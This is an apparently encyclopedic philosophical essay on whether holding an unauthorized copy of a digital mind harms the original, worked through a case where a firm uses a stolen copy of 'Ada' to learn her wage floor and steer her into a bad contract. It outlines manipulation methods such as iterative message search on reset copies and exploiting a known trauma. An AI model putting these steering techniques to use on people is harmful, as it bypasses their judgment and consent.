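# Using Unauthorized Copies of a Mind to Predict or Manipulate the Original

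## What a copy of a mind lets its holder do

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. The term covers emulations of human brains, and also artificial intelligence (AI) systems if any come to have interests of their own. Software is easy to duplicate, so someone else, such as a thief, a former employer or the company that hosts the mind, could end up with a copy that the mind never agreed to. The holder could run the copy, make it an offer or a threat, record its response, then reset it and try something else, to learn what the original will do or how to get it to do something. The original may not know this is happening. It is an open question whether using an unauthorized copy this way harms the original in a distinct way, or only through familiar injuries such as bad bargains, deception and lost privacy.

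Nobody has yet built an emulation of a human brain. Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose work was covered in the news report *Can software suffer?* (2014), described the basic plan as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model from the scan. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) defines whole-brain emulations as computer systems that mirror the brain's causal structure to a chosen level of detail, and allows that fine-grained ones may be decades away, if they ever arrive. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) says it is not obvious whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to any degree. This section concerns minds of the kind described in Bostrom and Shulman's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, which would have conscious experiences and desires, could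 reason and decide for themselves, and could have interests that matter in their own right.

### How a running copy differs from a file of facts

The copy-holder needs a snapshot of the mind's structure (its connections or, in an AI system, its learned parameters) and its state at one moment, including its memories. An AI system already consists of files. For an emulation, the first scan is the hard step, and copying is easy after that. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Hanson (2016) assumes that anyone with blank hardware can copy an existing emulation, or "em", into it. The new em starts with exactly the same memories and mental habits as the original, and their experiences diverge from then on. Hanson also expects ems to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, so an em might leave many snapshots, any of which a thief could take.

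Someone who holds a running copy of a person's mind can make the copy a new offer and observe how it responds, whereas someone who has only her medical records, old emails or a psychologist's report must infer her response from answers she has already given.

The holder can also run the copy repeatedly from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a living person. Someone who has just turned down an offer of $70,000 hears the next figure with that refusal in mind, and the other side never finds out how she would have responded to the second figure had it come first. With a snapshot, the holder can load the same state twice, change one thing and compare the answers. This is a controlled experiment on a single individual. Resetting also erases the copy's memory of the last attempt, so it cannot notice that it has heard the same pitch hundreds of times, grow suspicious or learn to resist.

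The holder can run many copies at once, and can run them fast. In Hanson's scenario, some ems (emulated minds) think at a thousand times human speed, with hardware costs rising roughly in proportion. A firm with a week before its next meeting could then put a copy through a thousand subjective weeks of rehearsal, or about nineteen years. The advantage shrinks if the original runs just as fast, but the firm can still rehearse with many copies while the original has only one life to prepare in.

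Finally, the holder can inspect every variable in the running program, and so need not rely on what the copy says. However, Hanson supposes that brains remain so poorly understood that people can make only a limited set of useful tweaks to an em (a brain emulation). A copy-holder in that position would have complete data on a mind but little idea what most of it meant.

Bradley and Saad illustrate all this with a thought experiment about Emma, an emulation that a company called OpenMind builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company puts her in staged situations, including false escapes into the real world. When she makes undesirable choices, it erases her memories, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. It also rolls her back to earlier, more productive states and makes short-lived copies to solve pieces of a problem. It tests which states suit which tasks and finds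 that she does much bureaucratic work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. Bradley and Saad are writing about how Emma herself is treated in the name of safety, and nobody in their story steals her. But what the company learned about the nap is the sort of fact that no dossier would contain and that Emma might not know about herself, and the company found it by trying different states.

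A surrogate model falls between a dossier and a copy: it imitates a person's mind but is built from observations of her rather than by duplication. Bostrom and Shulman imagine an AI that builds a detailed and accurate model of someone's inner thoughts and personality from her public behaviour, and they suggest that such an AI could conceivably violate privacy "merely by thinking". A surrogate may answer new questions, as a copy does, but its holder can be less sure that the original person would give the same answers.

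A running copy, unlike a file, may also be a person. Arbital's encyclopedia-style entry *Mindcrime* contains the argument that a sufficiently advanced model of a person will itself be a person, even if not the same person. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one. If so, rehearsing a frightening threat on a copy four hundred times causes four hundred experiences of fear, and the holder may do great harm to copies before doing anything to the original. That harm is serious, and it would exist even if the original had consented to everything or had died. The harm in dispute here is the separate one done to the original.

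### Three uses

The simplest use of a copy is to rehearse a negotiation. The holder plays out the coming conversation with the copy, sees which offers the copy accepts or refuses, and chooses its own moves accordingly. The original may receive only an offer she could have received anyway, but the holder now knows how her copy responded to it.

Someone who holds a copy can also use it to find out what persuades the original. They might learn whether she gives way to flattery or to appeals to fairness, whether she fears more for her savings than for her reputation, and at what hour she stops reading the small print. The holder could use such findings to persuade her honestly, by giving her reasons, or to manipulate her, by exploiting her weaknesses or bypassing her judgment. For example, a firm might learn that good evidence about workplace safety sways her, and supply that evidence. If it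 instead learned when she stops reading the small print and sent her a contract at that hour, it would be manipulating her.

A copy-holder can search for messages that steer the mind without regard to why they work. A program writes a few thousand messages, shows each to a freshly reset copy, keeps the ones that bring the copy closest to the desired response, alters them slightly and repeats the process. The resulting message might be an argument, or it might equally be an odd run of words with no apparent bearing on the matter. It is useful to the copy-holder only if it has the same effect on the original, and the degree to which it does is called transfer.

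Rehearsing a negotiation with a copy requires less fidelity to the original than using the copy to search for a message that will steer her. A forecast is useful in bargaining if it is more accurate than a guess, but a message tuned to one exact state of a mind may depend on details that the original no longer shares, because she has had new experiences since the copy was made.

### Where the idea comes from

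Early concern was mainly for the simulated minds rather than the people they resembled. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "mind crime" for an AI's mistreatment of morally significant beings inside its own computations. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading-group guide to the book, gives the example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. The guide also lists blackmail as a reason for simulating minds, since an AI could threaten to harm them in order to influence someone outside the computer. In "White Christmas", a 2014 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, the authorities draw a confession from a digital copy of a man and use it to convict the man himself.

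Hanson predicts that most ems would fear "mind-theft" because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. The stolen copy would suffer the torture and slavery, but the exposed secrets belong to the original as well. So may the investments, since a thief who can put a trained worker's copies on the market has taken the value of her training. Hanson does not list manipulation of the original. He also describes uses of copies that nobody need object to. For example, two ems can each put a short-lived copy into a sealed "safe" that lets out a single bit, so that one can show the other "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know" without revealing the secret. These copies also talk and are then discarded, but both parties chose the arrangement and know what gets out.

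Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions*, first drafted in 2020, describes how a copy could be used to test attacks on other minds. It lists experiments on exact copies among the ways it could become easier to modify or replace a mind, with or without its consent. Such experiments could show an attacker where a digital mind is psychologically weak and let him refine his methods before using them. He could then apply the results to an entire "copy clan", meaning all the copies of one mind. *Propositions* treats prediction more favourably, saying that copying AI systems whose goals do not depend on which copy they are yields a population with identical motives, and large datasets for predicting how its members will behave, which helps with coordination. It also warns that digital minds inside a privately owned computer could be copied and manipulated against their will with no one outside able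 to see it.

The proposition about vulnerabilities is one item in a list, with no argument for it and no estimate of how well such attacks would work, and the paper puts forward all its propositions "very tentatively". Its concern is scale, where one successful attack opens thousands of identical minds. A single original who has lived for a month since the copying is a harder case, because she is no longer identical to anything the attacker holds. The paper does not discuss whether she suffers some new kind of harm. Bostrom, Shulman, Sandberg and Hanson all had posts or affiliations at the same Oxford institute, so the recurrence of the theme in their work is not much evidence that people starting from different assumptions reached it independently.

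### Ada and the firm

Suppose Ada, a digital mind, is negotiating with a firm for a job. Her wage floor, the lowest salary she would accept, is $80,000, and only she knows it. The firm would pay up to $120,000, and ordinary haggling would have brought them to about $100,000. A month ago, without her knowledge, the firm obtained a copy of her from a leaked backup. The story has four versions.

1. **Storage.** The copy sits on a disk. Nobody ever runs it, and the two sides settle on $100,000.
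2. **Forecast.** The firm runs the copy and learns Ada's wage floor, but the result goes astray before the people doing the negotiating see it. They settle on $100,000 as before.
3. **Bargaining.** The negotiators see the forecast. They offer $81,000, decline to move, and Ada accepts.
4. **Steering.** The firm searches for messages that make the copy sign on worse terms, finds one, and sends it to Ada. She signs for $75,000.

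The forecast would not take long. Say the firm knows only that her floor is between $60,000 and $124,000. It offers the copy the midpoint, $92,000, as a final offer, and the copy accepts, so her floor is no higher than that. The firm then resets the copy and offers $76,000, which the copy refuses. Each run halves the range, so after six the firm knows her floor to within $1,000. This assumes the copy believes the offer is real and final, and answers the same way each time. If its answers are somewhat random, the firm needs more runs.

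In the steering version, Ada ends up taking the job at $75,000, which is below her own floor. The firm got this result by using something about how she decides. Even a perfect forecast of what she wants would not have been enough, because she does not want the job at that salary.

### Harm and wrong

Two accounts of harm matter for these cases. On the first, to harm someone is to set back one of her interests, meaning a stake she has in how something goes, such as her health, savings or reputation. On the second, an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The two usually agree, as in the bargaining version, where Ada's financial interest suffers and she is $19,000 a year worse off than if the firm had never had the copy.

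The two accounts of harm can give different results when a setback also brings a benefit. Without a forecast, the firm might have thought Ada too expensive and hired someone else. In that case, the copy revealed the lowest wage she would accept but also got her the job, so on the second account she may have suffered no harm overall. Similarly, the steering message might get her to sign a contract that is excellent for her and that she would have turned down out of pride. She would be better off financially, but the message would have set back her interest in making up her own mind, if she has such an interest.

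To wrong someone is to do something she had a claim on you not to do. Only a being with moral status, one whose interests matter for its own sake, can have such a claim. *The Interests of Digital Minds* (Bostrom, 2018) illustrates moral status with two examples. Someone who kicks over a pyramid of pebbles you stacked may have wronged you, but not the pyramid, which has no interests. Someone who kicks your dog with your permission has not wronged you, but he has still done something wrong, because he has harmed the dog. Ada has moral status by assumption, so the firm can both harm her and wrong her, and it can do either without the other. A locksmith who keeps a spare key to your house and lets himself in while you are out has wronged you, even if he leaves everything as he found it and you are no worse off. If a better candidate fairly gets a job Ada wanted, she is harmed but not wronged.

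The storage and forecast versions look much like the locksmith's visit. Ada gets the same job at the same salary and never finds out. Most people would say that the firm wronged her, if only by taking the copy. To say that it also harmed her, one has to name an interest that it set back. Privacy is an obvious candidate once the firm has run the copy and observed it. If the firm only stored the copy, the candidates are stranger, such as an interest in not being in someone else's power, which philosophers discuss as freedom from domination, or an interest in not being exposed to a risk that never materializes.

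On one view, the firm that holds the copy takes away Ada's strategic independence (her ability to make choices that an opponent cannot predict and exploit) and her psychological independence (her ability to form beliefs and make choices without others steering her through weaknesses they have identified). On this view, the loss is a harm in addition to any bad bargains, deception or lost privacy. On the rival view, those are the only harms, and if none of them occurs, the firm may have wronged Ada but has not harmed her.

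## The case that losing independence is a harm of its own

Philosophers and lawyers have described several interests that the firm might harm even if its copy of Ada doesn't affect her job or salary. People may have an interest in not living at someone else's mercy, in making their own choices, in keeping others from measuring their abilities, and in keeping their minds private. Few of the writers who defend these interests were considering copied minds, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to Ada.

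### Living at the firm's mercy

In political philosophy, someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices and only their goodwill stops them. This idea is central to republicanism, a tradition (unrelated to the American party) that the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived. A common liberal view is that people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them. Republicans object that this would make the slave of a kindly master free, even though he can do as he likes only while the master stays well disposed. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, therefore define a person as free in a choice to the extent that nobody else has the "uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily" in it.

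Applied to Ada, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is unfree in a choice to the extent that someone else can interfere in it and no outside control prevents them.
2. Interference includes physical obstruction, penalties, threats of penalties, and deception about what the options are or what they are worth.
3. The firm can use the copy to find out which threat or deception would work on Ada, and no court, regulator or contract governs what it does with the file.
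4. So the firm dominates Ada in her choice about the job, even if it never runs the copy.

This argument applies even to the storage version, and even if the firm is decent and promises Ada never to run the copy. A discussion in the online magazine Persuasion gives a precedent from the 1760s, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the American colonies, but declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists complained that they still had a master, even if he was kind for the moment. A firm that promised not to run the copy but kept the file would be in Parliament's position. Outside control would help Ada, for example if a regulator held the only key to the file. By the same reasoning, a thief who has the copy on an encrypted disk he can't open does not dominate her through it, because he can't use it.

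Lovett and Pettit want protections that hold whatever the powerful party turns out to want. On this republican view, a firm that could misuse the copy unchecked dominates Ada even if it is very unlikely to do so. This domination is distinct from the risk of misuse, which may be a separate harm.

Critics reply that on this definition nobody escapes domination, because some set of other people could always band together and stop a person from doing what she wants. The political theorist Keith Dowding called this the coalition problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the example of a professor whose students could drive her out of the classroom if they all chose to. Pettit and Christian List answered that a collection of people does not dominate anyone if it is not organized to act as one. The philosopher Thomas Simpson objected that republicans cannot rely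 on this answer, because they count on ordinary citizens, who are not organized in that way either, to rise up against a government that goes bad. If unorganized citizens already have the power to check a state, then the professor's students already have the power to drive her out.

Lovett later replied that only "latent teams" count, meaning groups whose members have already solved the problem of acting together or are about to. A student who charges the lectern has no reason to expect the others to follow. But when a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant hoping to use the restroom, the diners can rely on one another and on the staff to throw him out, and he cannot ignore that.

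This dispute does not help the firm much, whichever side is right. The firm is already organized and has managers, a budget and the file, so it has no coordination problem left to solve.

Lying is a harder case for the republican, because anyone who talks to Ada can deceive her, including her landlord and her sister. If the ability to deceive is enough for domination, many of the people she knows dominated her before anyone made a copy. A republican can answer that domination comes in degrees, and that laws against fraud restrain ordinary liars to some extent. But then the copy matters only for the power it adds to the firm's, and how much it adds is a question of fact. If messages that sway the copy rarely sway Ada, testing them on the copy adds little. The firm could also threaten to hurt the copy unless Ada signs. If she cares what happens to the copy, that is a threat to her, even if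 the copy is a poor guide to how she responds to messages.

The argument also covers less of the bargaining version than one might expect. When the firm offers $81,000 and refuses to change its offer, it does not obstruct, penalize, threaten or deceive anyone. It dominates Ada because it has the copy, as it did in the storage version, and the complaint about domination does not include the $19,000 she loses.

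Whether domination is a harm depends on why it is bad. According to Lovett and Pettit, republicans usually value freedom from domination because of its connection to a person's well-being, while Kantian republicans such as Rainer Forst ground it in duty. On Forst's approach, the firm wrongs Ada in all four versions, and nobody needs to show that her life goes worse, as the usual approach requires. Lovett and Pettit's rough test of adequate protection is whether people can look one another in the eye without any reason for fear or deference that comes from a power to interfere. A slave with a kindly master has to watch the master's moods and flatter him. Ada has a reason to be afraid, but she feels no fear and flatters nobody because she does not know the copy exists.

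Ada's position resembles that of someone whose spouse is unfaithful and never gets caught. Some philosophers think that such a person's life goes worse, and they can say the same of Ada's. Others count only losses that a person experiences or that change what happens to her, and they will say that the firm has wronged Ada without harming her. If she finds out about the copy, the second group will have much less reason to deny the harm, because she will start weighing her words and avoiding quarrels with the firm, which both groups can recognize as harms.

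### Being steered

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an autonomous person is part author of her own life. Philopedia's summary of his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom* lists independence and an adequate range of worthwhile options among his conditions for autonomy. Independence requires that nobody coerce or manipulate her. In the book's chapter *Freedom and Autonomy*, Raz uses this ideal to support the harm principle, which says that the law may coerce people only to prevent harm. The ideal is compatible with the principle because he treats damage to someone's autonomy as a way of harming her.

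That gives Ada a more direct argument than the republican one. Her life goes well partly because she shapes it herself, and she does that only if her choices come from her own judgment. When the firm sends her a message tuned to make her sign, her choice comes from the firm's efforts to get around that judgment. Her life then goes worse in that respect, even if the contract is good for her.

Raz distinguished coercion, which removes one of your options or attaches a penalty to it, from manipulation, which leaves your options alone and distorts how you choose between them. Manipulation is harder to distinguish from persuasion, since persuaders also try to change how people choose.

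Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with better and worse settings. Beliefs ought to be true, for instance, and fear ought to be proportionate to the danger. A persuader tries to move your levers toward what he thinks are the right settings, while a manipulator tries to move them away. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, instead emphasizes concealment. It describes a manipulator as someone who exploits a person's vulnerabilities to influence her decision in a way she isn't aware of, and a persuader as someone who appeals openly to her capacity to deliberate.

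The accounts conflict in some cases. A mother who openly works on her son's guilt until he feels far worse than his conduct deserves is manipulating him by Noggle's standard, but not by one that requires hidden influence. Most of what the firm would do in the steering version counts as manipulation on all of them. Suppose the firm learns that Ada once spent a month switched off because her money ran out, and that any reminder of that month makes her accept almost anything. The evening before she is due to sign, it sends her a friendly note that mentions how long some minds have been offline this year. Everything in the note is true, but it makes her far more afraid than her situation warrants, and she does not know why the firm sent it that evening.

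The case is harder when the firm uses a sound argument that it chose because it worked on the copy. Suppose the firm writes forty true statements about the job and tries each on a freshly reset copy. The copy responds most strongly to the statement that employees get free computing time after hours, which is worth about $8,000 a year to Ada. The firm tells Ada about the computing time, and she accepts $75,000. By her own reckoning the package is worth $83,000, above her floor.

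This does not look like manipulation on either account. The firm has given Ada a true belief about something that matters to her, so it has changed her beliefs for the better. She does not know why the firm told her about the computing time rather than the cafeteria, but she can see the argument and weigh it. Trial lawyers rehearse in front of mock juries and keep the arguments that persuade them, and few people would say that this testing makes a sound argument manipulative. Any complaint Ada has is about how the firm got the copy and what it did with it, and she would have that complaint even if the firm had never sent her the argument.

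The verdict could change if the firm left out a fact it knew would matter to Ada, such as that the free computing time ends after a year, because it would then be using a true statement to mislead her. It could also change if the argument was sound but something else persuaded her. The firm can check this by resetting the copy and sending the same message, in the same tone and at the same hour, with the computing time replaced by something Ada doesn't care about. If the copy still signs, the computing time was not what persuaded it. Unlike a salesman, a firm that has run this test can't honestly say it doesn't know why its pitch works.

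One objection to Raz is that nobody is independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that people have traditionally taken autonomy to connote independence, and so to reflect individualist assumptions. Parents, friends and advertisers shape everyone's choices, and Ada's programmers or the brain she came from shaped hers. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) suggests the beginning of an answer by reading Raz's account as deeply relational. On such a reading, a person who lacks full control over what shaped her can still have a complaint about what someone else did to her. If Ada signs a bad contract because a power fault left her confused, she has had bad luck, but if the firm writes a message to confuse her, it has taken over a decision that was hers.

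The same 2025 chapter disputes Raz's claim that autonomy has value only in the pursuit of what is good. The disagreement matters if the firm steers Ada away from a rival employer that would have cheated her. On Raz's claim, she loses little of value because the firm kept her from a bad option. If the claim is too strong, as the chapter concludes, she may have lost something of value even in this case.

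This argument makes the clearest case for a harm of any in this section. The harm is also more than deception, since the note about minds going offline contains no falsehood, and an odd run of words could make Ada sign without giving her a false belief. But the argument covers only the steering version. In the other three versions, nobody coerces or manipulates her, and her choice about the salary is as much her own as in ordinary haggling. Pedersen (2021), in *People Analytics and Individual Autonomy*, argues that employers already threaten workers' autonomy when they use opaque predictive algorithms to profile them without restraint. By Raz's standard, such profiling removes a worker's independence only when the employer goes on to coerce or manipulate her. The harm of steering is also not unique to copies, since a gifted con artist could steer Ada by instinct, though a copy may make this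 much easier.

### Declining to look inside

In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), the philosopher Ian Carter tries to explain why people are equals even though they differ in every measurable ability. John Rawls had suggested that equality depends on being rational enough, which a person either is or is not. But if being rational earns someone equal treatment, it is unclear why being more rational should not earn better treatment. Carter answers that respecting people means treating them as "opaque" and attending only to their outward features as agents. Once we know that someone is competent enough, we decline to grade her further. Carter calls this opacity respect.

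*Politics, Big Data and Opacity Respect* (2020) connects the idea to Carter's view that everyone has an interest in being able to cover up parts of themselves and so keep their outward dignity. The chapter argues that governments and other political actors have special reason not to use algorithms to "look inside" people.

*Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect* (Bennett 2018) applies Carter's idea to drugs that courts might impose on serious offenders to stop them reoffending. In Bennett's view, treating someone as an equal means taking what she says and does as coming from a competent agent, without probing the messy psychology behind it. A court that investigates which intervention would change an offender's behavior, and then uses what it finds, is no longer treating her as an equal. Bennett links this to the philosopher P. F. Strawson's "objective perspective", from which a person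 looks like a causal system whose inputs one can adjust to get the outputs one wants. The firm treats the copy in much the same way when it searches for a message that will steer Ada.

The argument covers only some of what the firm learns about Ada. Carter is concerned with people's capacities as agents, such as how well they reason and judge. A wage floor is not a capacity, and a brilliant negotiator and a muddled one could both have a floor of $80,000. So when the firm finds Ada's floor in six runs, it learns something she wanted to keep private, but it doesn't assess her capacities as an agent. It does assess them if it looks for the hour at which she stops reading the small print. Opacity respect therefore fits the steering version much better than the forecast or bargaining versions.

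It is also unclear whether a firm owes anyone opacity. Most people see nothing wrong with chess players studying their opponents' past games for weaknesses, or with employers setting aptitude tests. Carter's *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (2019) distinguishes two versions of the view. On the "state only" version, only the state owes citizens opacity, so the firm owes Ada none. On the "twofold" version, individuals must also treat one another's basic capacities for agency as opaque, and the state must do the same for certain further capacities. A private employer could then presumably test whether Ada is good at accounting, but could not rate her competence to run her own life and treat her accordingly.

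*Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect* (Carter 2022) proposes that opacity suits only some contexts, those in which we tend to favor treating people as equals. Hiring seems to be both kinds of context. Everyone expects the firm to treat applicants unequally when it ranks them, but the firm and the applicant it has chosen look more like equals when they meet and either can walk away. Consent also matters. Bennett considers teachers and therapists, who must look closely at how someone's mind works, and one of his replies is that people can waive their right to opacity. A candidate who sits an aptitude test does this, but Ada did not. The argument can therefore be extended to employers, though only in its twofold version and only for inquiries into how well someone functions as an agent. Bennett confines his paper to criminal justice and says he wants to start a discussion rather than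 settle one.

The forecast version raises a further difficulty because the negotiators never saw the result, so they could not have acted on it. As Bennett explains, Carter asks us only to keep what we know about each other out of our reasons for how we treat people, since we could not stop knowing it. Bennett compares this to tact. At times, though, Bennett also treats the inquiry itself as disrespectful, and on that reading the firm fails to respect Ada as soon as it starts probing how she decides. If the firm only looked up her wage floor, it is hard to find disrespect on either reading.

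Bennett comes closest to defending strategic independence. He holds that each party to a shared activity has a right to the space to decide what to contribute, and that it is normally wrong to pre-empt her. One could say that the firm pre-empts Ada when it learns her answer by bargaining with her copy first. This argument would cover the bargaining version. But if Ada also had a copy of the firm's negotiator and knew that he would go up to $120,000, the two sides might settle on $100,000 within a minute, and neither would have much to complain about in the bargain itself. This suggests that Ada objects mainly to the firm's being the only side that knew the other's answer in advance, which is a complaint about an unfair bargain.

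Bennett says that when others inspect a person's mind, something valuable between people disappears. He is explicit that his argument, unlike arguments from mental integrity, does not rest on a loss to the person inspected. On that reading, the argument from opacity respect shows that the firm wrongs Ada but leaves open whether it harms her. To show a harm, someone would have to appeal to her interest in outward dignity and argue that analysts she will never meet can damage it.

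### Reading a mind without opening it

Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, in *Towards New Human Rights in the Age of Neuroscience and Neurotechnology* (2017), proposed a right to mental integrity, with brain implants and similar devices in mind. They define a violation as directly accessing and manipulating a person's neural signals without her informed consent, in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. If we stretch "neural signals" to cover software, the firm may well do this to the copy, but it doesn't do it to Ada, because nobody touches the program she runs on and the steering message reaches her as ordinary text.

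One could widen the definition to include any influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. But as Bennett points out, outside causes shape everyone's thinking all the time, and people drink coffee, tea and alcohol without thinking they have given up the integrity of their minds. A defender of the wider definition needs to explain which influences help a person make sense of her life and which interfere with that. Bennett suggests that argument and persuasion help, and that drugs perhaps do not. This distinction is close to the one between persuasion and manipulation, so a wider right to mental integrity would protect Ada in much the same cases as Raz's condition of independence does.

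Ienca and Andorno also proposed a right to mental privacy, which protects the information in a person's brain from unauthorized access. This right fits Ada's case better, because the stolen file consists almost entirely of such information. But it would not help her if the firm had instead built a surrogate model from her emails and public behavior.

In *Predictive Privacy* (2021), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff holds that someone can violate your privacy by using data about many other people to predict sensitive facts about you, without your knowledge or against your will, if the prediction feeds into decisions that affect someone's well-being or freedom. Suppose a lender works out from your shopping that you are probably ill. You may have told nobody, and you may not know it yourself, so the lender has not stolen a secret. *Pixelated Person* describes the same practice in commerce and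 law, where algorithms use people's past preferences, activities and networks to build a picture of who they are and predict what they might like.

Bostrom and Shulman's remark about violating privacy "merely by thinking" rests on a more general claim, that new ways of analyzing information can threaten privacy just as new ways of collecting it can. They imagine an AI that takes ordinary photographs of a clothed person and shows what that person looks like naked. Simple versions already exist, and the public dislikes them. The photographs may all be public, so nobody has obtained anything they were not entitled to see, yet most people would think the person pictured has a serious complaint. If inference from public material can wrong someone, it is hard to see why inference from a stolen copy of her mind could not. Bostrom and Shulman do not say whether such a violation would be a harm.

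But people infer what others are thinking all the time. A friend notices that you have stopped complaining about work and guesses, correctly, that you are about to resign. If drawing the inference is enough to violate someone's privacy, anyone with a little social sense violates other people's privacy constantly. Under Mühlhoff's condition about decisions, the friend who does nothing with the guess has not violated your privacy, but neither has the firm in the forecast version, where no decision followed.

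A better reply is that you have some control over what a friend can guess. You can change the subject, keep a straight face, or keep complaining about work until the day you leave. Ada can't do any of this when someone questions her copy. The copy believes the offer is real and answers as she would, and she isn't there to decide what to reveal. If people have an interest in controlling what others learn about their minds, the firm sets back that interest when its analysts watch the copy respond, whether or not the result ever reaches the negotiators. On the account that counts any setback to an interest as a harm, the forecast version would then be a harm as well as a wrong, and so would the bargaining version and the testing that precedes steering. In the storage version, nobody has learned anything yet, so Ada has lost only her control over whether they will.

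This is probably the best argument that a forecast harms Ada even when it changes nothing that happens to her. However, the argument is about privacy. People who think the firm inflicts only familiar harms already count lost privacy among them, so they can accept the whole argument without granting that Ada has also lost independence.

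## The case that the harm is made up of familiar ones

A skeptic would say that "loss of independence" is only a new label for harms that people suffered long before anyone could copy a mind. One way to test this claim is to remove those harms from Ada's story one at a time and see whether any harm is left.

### Removing the harms

Five familiar harms could occur in Ada's case. She may get a worse bargain, and the firm may manipulate her or learn her secrets. She may become anxious if she finds out about the copy. The firm may also harm the copy by mistreating it, but this harms Ada only if she minds what happens to it.

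The steering version has the largest set of familiar harms to remove. Ada signs for $75,000 when negotiating would have got her about $100,000, so she loses about $25,000 a year. The firm has also manipulated her, and it learned a lot about her while it looked for the message. Suppose a court makes the firm pay the difference, releases her from the contract, and compensates her for the manipulation and the snooping. She could add that the firm took away her psychological independence, but it did that through the manipulation, which the court has already counted.

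In the bargaining version, Ada loses $19,000 a year and a secret. Suppose instead that the firm had no copy, but one of its managers overheard her on a train telling her sister she would take $80,000. The firm again offers $81,000 and refuses to go higher. She loses the same money and the same secret. If the copy harmed her in some further way, she should be worse off with the copy than with the eavesdropper. The only clear difference is that the firm could learn many other things from the copy, which is a larger loss of privacy.

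The only loss in the forecast version is privacy, and the storage version doesn't involve even that. Ada gets her usual salary, and nobody has sent her a message or learned anything about her. She doesn't know about the copy, so she isn't anxious. The copy has never run, so it has had no experiences. If the loss of independence is a separate harm, it should be easiest to see here, where no other harm is present.

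The account of harm that Bowen (2022) adopts in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* supports the skeptic. On that account, the only test of harm is whether an event left someone worse off than she would otherwise have been. The stored file has therefore not harmed Ada, unless her well-being includes something besides her pay, her experiences and her secrets. The account has trouble with backup causes, however. Suppose a second employer also had her file and would have paid her $81,000 if the first had not. Then the first firm's bargaining leaves her no worse off than she would have been anyway, so on this account it seems to have done her no harm. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a version of the rival causal account, on which an event harms a person if it causes her to be worse off. That account may deal better with the two employers, but it doesn't obviously change the verdict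 on the storage version, because a file that nobody opens has not made Ada worse off in her pay, her experiences or her secrets.

The removal test assumes that each harm can be removed separately, which may not be possible. People may want to keep their weak spots and the lowest wage they would accept private mainly because others could exploit them. If so, removing the loss of privacy also removes some of the loss of independence, and finding that nothing remains proves little. Nothing remains of a burn either after subtracting the pain, the damaged skin and the scar, yet burns are still harms. The skeptic can accept this. She claims that the loss of independence should not be counted in addition to the other harms, just as a doctor who had listed the pain, the skin and the scar would not list the burn as a further injury.

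### Whether a risk of harm is already a harm

One candidate remains in the storage version, which is the risk itself. The firm could have run the copy at any time, so Ada was in danger for a month. This complaint differs from domination, which does not depend on how likely the firm is to act. Ada faced what Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, calls a "pure risk", one that never leads to the harm it threatens and that the victim knows nothing about.

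The best-known argument for counting pure risk as a harm is in the legal scholar Claire Finkelstein's 2003 article *Is Risk a Harm?* As Rowe presents it, her argument is that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks. Other things being equal, we prefer to have a chance of a benefit and to avoid a chance of a harm. If it is bad for us when others frustrate our preferences, someone who imposes a risk on us makes us worse off at that moment, whatever happens later. Ada would certainly prefer that the firm had no copy of her.

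Bowen objects that most desires to avoid risk are derivative: we have them only because we want something else. In an example he borrows, Dan wants snow in the mountains so that he can ski. It snows, but he never goes skiing, so getting the snow does not seem to have made his life any better. In the same way, people want to avoid the risk of injury because they want to avoid injury. If they are exposed to the risk but never injured, the thwarted desire to avoid the risk does not make them worse off.

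Bowen illustrates how odd the alternative would be with someone who would be fully compensated for a harm, and so does not mind suffering it, but still objects to the risk. Ada's case is different. Suppose a reliable insurer promised to compensate her fully for any loss the file caused. Many people in her position would still want the file gone, much as they would want a stranger to hand over an intimate photograph he had sworn never to look at. So Ada may object to the firm having her mind, whatever follows from it, and a desire theorist could then say that the firm harms her by keeping the file. But that desire is about who has her mind, and it would be just as strong if the chance of anyone running the file were one in a billion, so it gives little support to the idea that the risk harms her. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the desire-based account against objections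 of this sort, but grants that the dominant view is on the other side.

Rowe's own objection is that a risk cannot interfere with anybody's interests. He imagines that Beth has connected a lottery machine to a gun and pointed the gun at Adam, who doesn't know about it. The machine holds twenty balls, and the gun fires if number 13 comes up. A perfect predictor, who knows all the causes at work, can see that number 13 will not come up. Someone looking after Adam's interests who knew of this prediction would pay nothing to have the machine switched off. Rowe argues that if the risk itself were harming Adam, removing it would be worth some money. By the same reasoning, a lawyer who knew for certain that nobody would ever run Ada's copy would have no reason to spend Ada's money on getting it deleted, at least not to protect her salary.

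Rowe considers the reply that real people cannot know such things. He answers that the risk then exists only in somebody's beliefs, and a belief in Beth's head cannot set back Adam's interests. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, thinks he can avoid this objection by defining risk differently. He proposes that the objective probability of an event is the degree of belief an ideal reasoner would have after learning all the relevant facts. Facts about the world then determine a risk, much as they determine the temperature, and the risk can make a person unsafe without her knowing. On this definition, Rowe's predictor is not a counterexample, because if the predictor can be certain that number 13 won't come up, the probability was zero and Adam faced no risk.

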